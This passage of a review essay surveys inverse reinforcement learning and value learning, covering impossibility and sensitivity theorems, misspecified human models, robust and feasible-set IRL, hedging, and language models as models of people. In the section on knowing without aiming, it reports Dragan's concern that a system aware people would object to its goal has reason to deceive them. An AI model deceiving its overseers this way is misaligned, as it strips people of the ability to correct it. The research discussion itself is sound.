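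This last part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true pair could have the shortest program of all. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, called an assumption about the complexity of the true pair strong and unjustified, but found the authors' later explanation convincing. The sign reversal needs only a language that can express a minus sign briefly, and it is enough to show that simplicity doesn't identify the reward.

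Yet people work out each other's goals all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as a belief that others are roughly rational. Shah admits in a discussion of his essay that people do surprisingly well at this given the impossibility result, and suggests that they may be born with the right prior. So a learner may be able to infer rewards if someone gives it suitable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice.

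One candidate is resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that it may avoid the problem because, unlike simplicity, it treats people as trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea, but thought it would be extremely difficult in practice and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

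### Why the supplied model will be wrong

Hardly anyone disputes that the model of human behaviour supplied to a value learner will contain errors. According to Skalse and Abate, a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, behavioural psychology and artificial intelligence. They think it will never be realistic to remove all misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Orsini and colleagues found in 2021 that human data differ detectably from data simulated with the standard models, so those models are still misspecified.

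Some of the difficulty would remain even if we could predict people perfectly. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that always worked. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may believe that he would start again anyway. A learner that thinks Bob values smoking will predict his choices well in a wide range of situations, real and hypothetical. But an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments would probably not be helping him. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn these judgements into formal assumptions.

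### How a small error ruins the reward

The sensitivity theorems prove the fourth premise, but some of the rewards used in the proofs are strange, like Tom's feelings about the gym. Steinhardt and Evans give an example with an ordinary reward, in which a person does 99 days of dull work to reach a goal on day 100. If a model that includes the goal wrongly predicts a break on just two of the days, it predicts the person's behaviour less well than a model in which the person enjoys dull work.

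Longer projects make this worse. If the goal comes after 1,000 days, the model that leaves it out is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the better model still loses if it makes two mistakes. The learner's error may show only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the learner will predict that the person will ignore it and carry on with the work they supposedly enjoy. An assistant built on this model would have no reason to mention the shortcut.

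Unlike the example, the theorems assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do if a shortcut appeared. That knowledge would expose the mistake in the example, so part of the trouble there is a lack of data. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner could focus on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. This might work, but it requires someone to know which predictions those are.

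### What Shah and Skalse conclude

Shah concludes that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim, though he doesn't call it impossible. A behavioural model with only mild errors might be good enough. Researchers might look inside the brain to see which planner a person uses, or require that conclusions drawn from people's words mostly agree with those drawn from their actions. Shah thinks these approaches often would not find a person's true reward function, but could still find one that is good enough. He doesn't think making the system uncertain about the reward solves the problem.

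Skalse is more pessimistic. In his view, IRL should probably be abandoned if errors in the reward need not be proportional to errors in the model. He proved that they need not be, and wrote in 2025 that he would not currently put much hope on IRL, even with help from new breakthroughs in AI. He adds that the matter is not fully settled, because some of the results concern the simple behavioural models in current use, and more realistic ones might do better. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate conclude only that IRL should be used cautiously.

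In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse expects that someone will eventually give an AI system a reward function to optimise in some large, open-ended domain, because he thinks that only a system with something to maximise can go far beyond what people know how to do. If IRL can't supply a reliable reward function, another method will have to. Shah, by contrast, leans towards the view that AI systems shouldn't be built to maximise an explicit reward at all.

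### Values may not be a reward function

All of this assumes that the person has a true reward function for the learner to find, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question. A reward function assigns value to one step at a time, so it can depend on the past only if the current state records it. If you promised on Monday to visit a friend on Saturday, whether it is fine to stay at home on Saturday depends on that promise, so the state has to include it. Designers can add promises to the state, but they would also have to add everything else in the past that people care about.

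A reward function could instead assign values to whole histories. But the person's behaviour would then constrain the answer even less, because a function that gives 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to every other history will always fit.

Reward functions also can't represent values that have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either is better, yet the options needn't be equally good. If they were, a slightly cheaper flat in one country would settle the matter, which seems wrong. A reward function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so it can't represent options that are neither ranked nor equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people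 have such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that a single numerical scale can at best approximate what someone wants.

If humans have no true reward function, even a perfect behavioural model would not fully solve the problem. The sensitivity theorems concern how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and that distance would be undefined. An IRL algorithm would still return a reward function, and nothing in its output would show that there was no true reward to infer.

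Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the stronger claim that the "true utility function" some learners try to estimate does not exist. He infers this from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Such a learner can be uncertain about which reward function a person has, but it assumes that they have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep several scores side by side instead of adding them up. Spizzirri replies that the system must eventually act, and will then have to weight the scores, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

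But the person deciding whether to emigrate also has to choose. If no weighting of freedom against security is correct, then neither choice is a mistake, and a system that picks one hasn't got the person's values wrong. The danger is that a system with a single reward function will make such choices for people without detecting that there was anything to ask.

Spizzirri also argues that a fixed reward becomes outdated because a capable system changes the world in which people's values were expressed. An assistant may learn that it needs a user's explicit approval before any important action. If users come to trust it enough to approve whatever it proposes, the approval no longer protects them, and a reward that counts approvals will not reflect the change.

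### Aiming for less

Most of these critics would still let systems learn what people want in limited tasks. Shah favours systems that learn people's goals in particular domains, keep receiving human feedback and accept correction. He also suggests that systems could learn human norms and follow them while carrying out a task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. They would have a general-purpose assistant follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would agree on through negotiation. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a bounded task and outside monitoring.

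Narrow value learning doesn't require proof that the inferred reward is safe to maximise, because people can correct the system when it goes wrong. But Shah's own remark about economic incentives applies here too, since somebody may still build a system that maximises a reward in all domains if narrow systems can do much less.

### Does the lack of a guarantee mean failure?

A method can work without a guarantee. Nobody has proved that the reward function behind Google Maps is close to what drivers want, but using it improved their routes. Steinhardt and Evans, who supplied several of the examples in this argument, still call IRL "a promising route to consider". The theorems prove that people like Tom are possible, but ambitious value learning will fail for this reason only if real people resemble him in ways that matter, and the argument as it stands includes no premise about how often they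 do.

Skalse replies that very powerful systems need a higher standard of assurance than purely empirical methods can give. He wants quantitative guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can check. Misspecification makes this demand more reasonable, because a wrong reward can fit all of the data, and testing it against more behaviour of the same kind may not expose the error. A system that invents new strategies will also reach situations in which nobody has compared its reward with what people want. A one-in-a-hundred chance of badly misreading someone is tolerable in a route planner, because the driver can ignore the route, but not in a system that nobody can stop.

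This is a good reason not to give such a system a reward function inferred with today's behavioural models, but a weaker reason to replace IRL with another way of learning rewards, since the alternatives have no guarantee either. Skalse writes that every reward learning method relies on assumptions about ethics and human psychology, and that we should not expect to get them exactly right. Narrow value learning avoids the difficulty by lowering the stakes. Keeping the ambitious aim requires showing that the remaining errors in the behavioural model can be made small or harmless enough for the inferred reward to be safe.

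## The case that better models of people yield better rewards

Nobody can remove every error from a behavioural model, but work on the model is still worthwhile if each improvement makes the inferred reward more accurate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that improvements have this effect under certain conditions, and that without those conditions a nearly perfect model can lead to a very wrong reward.

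Their learner has a finite record of behaviour and knows the form of the reward function, but not some of the numbers in it, such as the value of a drink. These numbers are the reward parameters, θ. The learner chooses the θ under which its model gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, which is 0 when the two agree and grows as the model gives too little probability to things the person does. If someone goes to the café on 88 per cent of afternoons, and the model predicts 80 per cent from their true reward, the divergence is

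0.88 ln(0.88/0.80) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.20) ≈ 0.02

### A person built to fool the learner

The negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any behavioural model, any record of behaviour and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward parameters are wrong by about half of the possible range. Each recorded action is also the one that person was most likely to take.

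The proof constructs this person from the recorded actions. It picks true parameters far from the ones the learner will infer. With any other parameters, the person behaves exactly as the model predicts. With these, they are unusually likely to act within a tiny interval around each recorded action. They still seldom do so because the intervals are so small, so the model remains nearly right about them, but every action the learner has seen lies inside one of those intervals.

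In an example from the paper, the action is a number between 0 and 1. We can think of it as the setting of a heating dial, with θ as the setting the person likes best. Someone who likes the cold has a θ near 0, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval at the top of the dial. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, they still choose a setting there less than once in a thousand tries. A learner that has seen only one setting, at the very top, will conclude that the person wants as much heat as possible.

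Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the actions the learner happened to see. The record is also unrepresentative, since the person nearly always chooses some other setting, so more data would correct the mistake. The errors that Skalse and Abate describe would remain, because their learner already has unlimited data.

### When the error stays in proportion

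The positive theorem requires behaviour to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters θ. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

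If the person and the model both meet this condition, then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average runs over the states that the person visits. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the bound is (2/0.5) × 0.02 = 0.08. This is a squared error, so the error itself is typically no more than √0.08, or about 0.28. A model with half the divergence brings the bound down to 0.04 and the typical error to 0.2.

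With unlimited data, the true parameters fit the person's behaviour less well than the inferred ones, but by no more than the divergence. Strong log-concavity makes the fit worsen by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the inferred parameters, so the true ones cannot be far away. This argument needs strong log-concavity only for the learner's model, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the person too.

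The guarantee is weak when c is small, which happens when behaviour reveals little about the strength of a preference. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curve bends by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. When p is 88 per cent, this is about 0.11, so 2/c is at least 19. When p is 99 per cent, it is about 0.01, and 2/c is at least 200. If someone nearly always goes to the café, a model can be almost exactly right about how often they go and still be far wrong about how much they want to.

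Even the behaviour of an unbiased, slightly noisy agent can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of an agent at the centre of a three-by-three grid, where going up leads to the better of two rewards, one worth θ and the other 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6. In between, both rewards are middling and another direction is better. As θ rises from 0 to 10, going up therefore becomes less attractive and then more attractive again.

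The paper also gives bounds for the two mistakes that Skalse and Abate examined, a wrong discount factor and a wrong transition function. If the person discounts by γ\* and the learner assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward per step) × |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

The bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, so the problem disappears as that error approaches zero. But with two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 200, ten thousand times the divergence in the café example. The bound is therefore far too loose to show that an error of 0.01 is safe.

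### Tests in grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues then used simulations to measure how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. In one set of tests, an agent crossed a grid of 32 squares, avoiding lava, to reach a goal worth 3, or stopped at a nearer square worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated within a range of 1 to 4. It assumed that the agent was noisily optimal, but the agent either underestimated the risk of going astray or gave too little weight to future rewards. On all three maps, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed and true models of the agent.

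The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others were still learning to fly.

Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the true human behaviour. They then started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in the human policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model came closer to the human policy, and small errors in the model did not lead to a terrible reward.

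These results are good evidence that small errors in the model can be harmless when the learner already knows nearly everything about the reward. Each test had only one unknown number, so the learner could not infer a reward as strange as that of Tom, who hates going to the gym and is hugely relieved to leave. The model in the last test also moved straight towards the truth. Psychologists who improve a real model don't know the truth in advance, and may correct one bias while leaving another in place.

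### What the guarantee leaves out

The positive theorem is consistent with Skalse and Abate's results because its conditions exclude their examples. Tom and Maya behave identically, and so would anyone whose reward lay on a straight line between theirs. If θ can vary along that line, the log-probability curve is flat, c is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem therefore applies only if designers have already restricted the reward function so that no two values of θ lead to the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues also limit the size of the reward at each step, but the theorem about discount factors does not.

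Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases the data fit more than one reward. Hong and colleagues treat this ambiguity as separate from misspecification, but the example of Tom and Maya shows that the two interact. A wrong discount factor causes such large errors in the inferred reward because very different rewards fit the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate also object to using the distance between parameters. This distance can be tiny even when the learner has reversed someone's preference, as with the person who barely prefers the café to staying at home, whereas the STARC distance would then be 1. Hong and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that nobody knows where a system will use the reward and that some environments will magnify any small disagreement between two rewards. They accept that finding a better distance is a task for future work.

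Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and point out that the paper leaves open whether it holds in ordinary circumstances. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost", and concluded that improving human models will probably lead to better rewards. The theorem doesn't cover people who almost meet the condition. With unlimited data, however, only the learner's model has to meet it, and designers can check that. The grid example shows that they can't assume even a noisily rational model meets it.

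### Learning people's biases from data

One way to get a better model is to learn from people's behaviour how they plan, instead of choosing a list of biases by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that inferring both planning and reward from behaviour is impossible without assumptions, so the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also either gave the learner 7,000 tasks with known rewards or started the network as a near-optimal planner and adjusted it from there.

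They tested both methods on twelve simulated people in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each type came in a noisy and a noiseless version. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the learner models the person | Optimal person | Noisily rational person | Average of all twelve |
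|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87 | 9 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74 | 91 | 80 |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adjusts | 89 | 91 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 98 | 9 | 72 |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network, which can only approximate planning, outweighed the benefit. For an optimal person, the exact planner earned 98 per cent and the networks no more than 89. Learning compares better on the averages because the exact planner failed badly with some of the noisy people. When the researchers removed the near-optimal starting point and gave the learner no known rewards, the result fell to about zero, as expected, because such a learner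 cannot tell a reward from its opposite.

A person's reward function is hard to know outside a simulation. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter who asks people for their reward functions must interpret the answers using assumptions about the same biases the experiment is meant to measure. They therefore also used simulated people, with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over chance events.

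They found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess about the reward. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that a partly corrected model is worth having.

Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the learner modelled them correctly. A perfectly rational person who prefers the café goes every afternoon, so their behaviour shows only that going is better. A Boltzmann-rational person goes on 88 per cent of afternoons, which also shows how much better it is. In a driving example, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on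 the wrong side of the obstacle to make quick progress. So human irrationality does not in itself hinder value learning. However, the learner in the main experiments had only 64 candidate rewards to choose from, and the true one was always among them.

People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out which films they enjoy. If we assume only that this person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, a system can learn which option is best for them but not how much they value the rest. Someone who always watches thrillers may love thrillers and hate everything else, or may like every genre equally. If the person settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known amount of noise, the system can work out how much more they value one option than another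 from how often they choose each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this assumption is demanding, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person must eventually know the exact value of every option. Their proofs do not cover people who settle into some other pattern.

### Language models as models of people

At the end of her 2023 talk, Dragan admitted that years of work on human modelling had brought her only a little progress, and she hoped large AI models could help. Language models learn from a lot of writing about what people do and why, so they may capture patterns in behaviour that no researcher has written as a formula.

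The first careful tests were discouraging. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 against an even chance of $10. When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would take whichever gamble paid more on average. The predictions of GPT-4o, then a leading model, correlated with this rule at 0.94, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

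The study also tested how models infer preferences from choices, as value learning requires. The models read 47 decisions in which someone chose between groups of sweets, and judged how strongly each decision suggested a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the decisions correlated with people's ranking at 0.97. Liu and colleagues explain this by citing an older finding that people, too, interpret others as more rational than they are. A language model can therefore seem to understand people well because it makes the same mistake as the people judging it. A value learner that relied on such a model would come close to assuming that people choose optimally, which is the standard assumption that tolerates the least error.

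Someone can reasonably prefer a guaranteed $5 to a gamble with a higher average payout, perhaps because they value security. So we can't tell from a bad prediction whether the language model is wrong about people's biases or about their preferences.

Later studies found better predictions in some settings. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 1,648 people worked through six classic decision problems with a chatbot. Language models predicted each person's choices from the earlier conversation and some facts about the person. The predictions reproduced people's tendency to be swayed by wording and to stick with the status quo, and they also showed these biases growing stronger when the conversation was more complicated. The GPT-4 models did better than the newer GPT-5, so a more capable model is not always a better model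 of people.

The size of a bias seems harder to get right than its direction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that language models reproduced the direction of known effects in business decisions but were, on average, more rational than the human participants. In a forecasting task where the ideal reaction to the latest change was 0, four models reacted by between 0.15 and 0.40. The direction may be enough to warn a designer about a bias, but a learner that infers rewards by inverting a behavioural model needs accurate probabilities.

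Other researchers have studied the choices that language models make for themselves, which is weaker evidence of how well they can predict people's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length are more consistently rational than other models and maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models became more human-like in questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Similar choices can also have different causes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes models whose overall choices looked human but came from a strong tendency to follow the most recent outcomes, which people did not share. Such a model could stop matching people's choices as soon as the pattern of outcomes changed.

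Training on human choices greatly improves prediction of human behaviour. *Centaur* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. The model predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment, and did well on tasks unlike those in its training. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, objects that the model captures behaviour without capturing the thinking behind it.

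For value learning, this objection is the same as Christiano's point about perfect mimicry. A system that predicts every choice still needs a way to identify which choices were mistakes. Language models have an advantage here over a learner that only observes behaviour, because people write about their regrets and each other's errors. But *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models infer people's preferences incorrectly from their behaviour, and tend to copy a biased choice even when it is explicitly labelled as biased in the text. If so, they fail to use the information that would distinguish people's preferences from their mistakes.

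### Knowing what people want without aiming for it

In her earlier work, Dragan imagined a robot that knocked down a carefully built house of cards while cleaning a room, because it did not know that anyone cared about it. In a later talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) said that Google's model Gemini would know that people care about the house of cards. But developers don't know how to extract this knowledge and make it the system's objective. They train the system on a reward inferred from human feedback, so any error in that reward still affects what the system tries to do. Dragan thinks this may be more dangerous than ignorance, because a system that knows people would object to its goal has a reason to deceive them. A system that doesn't know its goal is wrong has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people can correct it.

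One remedy is to ask the language model what people want and use the answer as the objective. Dragan calls this promising, but shows that the answers were unreliable. She asked a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if making their lives better was too costly. When she asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, it answered no, because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked for only a yes or no, it answered yes. An objective built from such answers would depend on the phrasing of the question.

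Dragan also recommends that a system keep track of many possible rewards instead of settling on one. This would help when the feedback leaves a question open, such as whether people who like a few emojis would like many. But she warns that it would not help when the feedback is systematically biased, because the system would become confident in a wrong reward.

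## Making the inference robust and hedging across behavioural models

Even a much better model of people will contain errors, so some researchers try to make the inference tolerate them. One approach, robust IRL, looks for an answer that remains acceptable across a range of possible errors. Another is hedging, in which the learner considers several behavioural models at once and uses the data to weight them.

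### Training against an opponent

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner whose environment has a different transition function from the expert's. A self-driving car, for instance, may have to learn from someone whose car handles differently. The learner doesn't know the expert's transition function and sees only the share of time the expert spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its reward function depends only on the state, because the right action in one environment may be wrong in the other.

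The standard maximum causal entropy algorithm looks for a policy that divides its time between states exactly as the expert did. A small example from the paper, which we can picture as a driving problem, shows how this can fail. A driver wants to reach a parking space, worth 1 at every later step, and to avoid a ditch, worth −1. The expert always steers for the space, but the road is icy and 10 per cent of attempts end in the ditch. The learner's road is dry, so it can match the expert's record only by driving into the ditch on purpose 10 per cent of the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of 9.

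The robust algorithm adds an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes over the controls:

1. Start with a guess at the reward for each state.
2. Find the learner's best policy in a game against the opponent. At each step, the learner chooses the action with probability α and the opponent chooses it with probability 1 − α. The learner tries to maximise the reward plus the usual entropy bonus, and the opponent tries to minimise it.
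3. Work out how much time this mixture of the two policies spends in each state.
4. Raise the reward of states where the mixture spends less time than the expert did, and lower it where the mixture spends more. Go back to step 2 until the times match.
5. Keep the learner's policy and discard the opponent's.

With α = 0.9, the opponent steers into the ditch whenever it has control, which explains the expert's accidents. The learner's own policy therefore heads for the parking space every time and earns the full 9.

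The opponent approximates the worst case over all transition functions within a distance of 2(1 − α) from the learner's own. It is somewhat weaker than the true worst case because it can use only the actions available in the learner's environment. Viano and colleagues measure the distance between two transition functions by adding up the differences in the probabilities of each outcome, for every state and action, and taking the largest total. For example, a bus that is on time with probability 0.9 instead of 0.89 gives a distance of 0.02.

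For the standard algorithm, the mismatch costs at most

γ × (largest reward) × (distance) / (1 − γ)²

compared with what the same algorithm would earn from an expert in the learner's own environment. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a distance of 0.02 gives a bound of 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, where the best and worst possible totals are at most 20 apart. At 0.99 the bound is 198 out of a possible 200, which guarantees almost nothing.

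The bound for the robust algorithm is usually even looser, because it replaces γ × (distance) with γ × (distance) + 2(1 − α). The robust algorithm has the better guarantee only if no policy in the learner's environment can match the expert's record and α is suitably chosen. So the main evidence that the opponent helps comes from the small example and from experiments.

Those experiments used grid worlds in which the expert's moves had up to a 20 per cent chance of leading to a random square. The standard algorithm did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one performed almost as well as a policy optimised for the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust algorithm sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, which Viano and colleagues attributed to excessive caution. The main comparisons used the value of α that worked best. A designer who couldn't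 check results against the true reward would have to choose α from a rough estimate of the mismatch. An opponent that is too weak lets the losses grow as before, while one that is too strong slightly reduces performance.

This method protects only against a mismatch between two environments. It assumes that the expert acts optimally and understands their own environment. It therefore doesn't cover someone who thinks the bus is more reliable than it is, because that person plans with the wrong transition function. Nor does it address a wrong discount factor or any other bias in how people plan. The guarantee also covers the learner's performance, and it weakens as the largest reward grows. For the passenger who values a late arrival at −179, it allows a very large loss.

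### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can return every reward function compatible with the behaviour, called the feasible set, instead of choosing one. If a person acts optimally, this set contains every reward function under which their policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups of people who all make mistakes. Someone must specify an upper limit on how much reward each person loses by acting suboptimally. The feasible set then contains every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

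Suppose we believe that the café-goer loses at most 0.3 per afternoon through bad choices. If going is worth x more than staying at home, the 12 per cent of afternoons spent at home cost them 0.12x on average, so x can be at most 2.5. If staying at home is better, the trips are the mistakes, and going can be worse by at most 0.3/0.88, or about 0.34. The possible values of x therefore run from −0.34 to 2.5 and include the true value, 2. A second person with the same preferences goes on 96 per cent of afternoons and loses at most 0.1. Adding them narrows the range to between −0.10 and 2.5. (The paper also fixes the overall scale of the reward, which this example leaves out.)

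The method needs no formula for how mistakes arise. It covers noise, forgetfulness and procrastination, as long as the total reward they lose stays within the limit. The limit can also allow for some errors in the assumed discount factor. Tom, who hates the gym but feels great relief on leaving, goes there on 73 per cent of evenings. A learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.98 calculates that, under his true reward function, the gym is worse than going straight home by 0.04. His trips therefore seem to lose him only about 0.03 per evening, and with a limit of 0.3, his true reward function stays in the set. If his rewards were instead −990 for going to the gym and 1,002 for going home from it, he would still go on 73 per cent of evenings. But the learner would then calculate that the gym is worse by about 9. His trips would seem to lose him about 6.6 per evening, so the set would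 exclude his true reward function.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding people can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions, and that the true one stays in the set if the stated limits are correct. They also show that a learner can recover suitable rewards even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. For this to work, each seriously wrong reward must be ruled out by at least one person's limit, and the limits must be close to what people really lose.

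They tested this in a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one shortcut. The researchers measured how far a fully informed policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. As the group grew from 1 person to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy learner, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that learner kept fitting the habits of people who missed most of the shortcuts.

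In another test, they trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the tools correctly. With the feasible-set method, the model scored a correct solution higher than a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy. A model that gave every solution the same score would get 50 per cent.

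The weak point is that the limits are hard to set, because nobody can measure how much reward a person loses without already knowing what that person wants. A limit that is too high rules out few reward functions, and one that is too low may exclude the true one. The data may not expose such an error, because the set of possible reward functions never becomes empty. A person indifferent between all outcomes would lose nothing whatever they did, so indifference satisfies every limit. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting loose and gradually tightening them.

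Because the set always includes useless rewards, the learner also needs a rule for choosing among them. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators do best compared with a poor policy, such as acting at random. In the café example this gives 2.5, the top of the range. A system could instead plan using the whole set of rewards, a form of conservative optimisation.

### Hedging, and how the hedge disappears

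In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, Alice leaves her paper until the last of nine days. Her case shows the benefit of considering more than one behavioural model. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and finishing it gives her a reward R that the learner has to infer. Finishing later is worth very slightly less, so a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. A learner that assumes she is optimal with some noise therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that R is less than 1, which is why six days were enough to mislead it.

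Their other learner hedges by allowing that Alice may be noisily optimal or may discount hyperbolically. It updates the probability of each possibility along with its estimate of R. Suppose that Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, and that finishing the paper brings her 2.2 on the day after she does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.2/2 = 0.1 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.2/3, or about 0.23, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every morning until the last day, when she can no longer put the work off and does it because 0.1 is better than nothing. Under hyperbolic discounting, her waiting is compatible with caring about the paper, so this learner never rules that out.

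This works because one of the models on the learner's list describes Alice. No list will contain an exact model of a real person, and if every model on it is wrong, the learner can still become nearly certain of one and stop hedging. Suppose one of two wrong models fits better by an average of 0.05 nats (units of natural log-probability) per observation, which means it gives each observed action about 5 per cent more probability on average. Over 200 observations, this advantage multiplies to a factor of e^(0.05 × 200) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even if the designers had started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the other model, the learner would now favour the better-fitting model by more than 200 to 1.

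One model may fit a person's behaviour better than another for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. A model of Alice might fit better because it predicts which days she takes off, yet be wrong about whether she cares about the paper. In the example of the 99 days of dull work, the model with the wrong goal also predicted better.

Other models can't be distinguished by any amount of behavioural data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is always possible for two models to predict exactly the same behaviour from opposite rewards. Observations then leave the odds between the two models unchanged. If the designers gave one model a probability of 90 per cent at the start, it still has 90 per cent after a million observations. The system remains hedged, but the size of the hedge reflects only the designers' initial opinion. The same is true of Bob the smoker if he values smoking under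 one model, is addicted under another, and both predict all of his choices equally well.

A learner can thus discard a model for reasons unrelated to the reward, and may have no evidence about which model leads to the right reward. Adding models with learned biases gives it more candidates, but the problem remains unless one of them is right.

### Why more data can make a wrong model worse

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to each possibility before seeing the data, and updates these to a posterior. If one of the possibilities is correct, under fairly mild conditions the posterior settles on it as data accumulate. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) explain in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that if none of them is correct, the posterior settles on the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Hong and colleagues used the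 same measure of fit for behavioural models.

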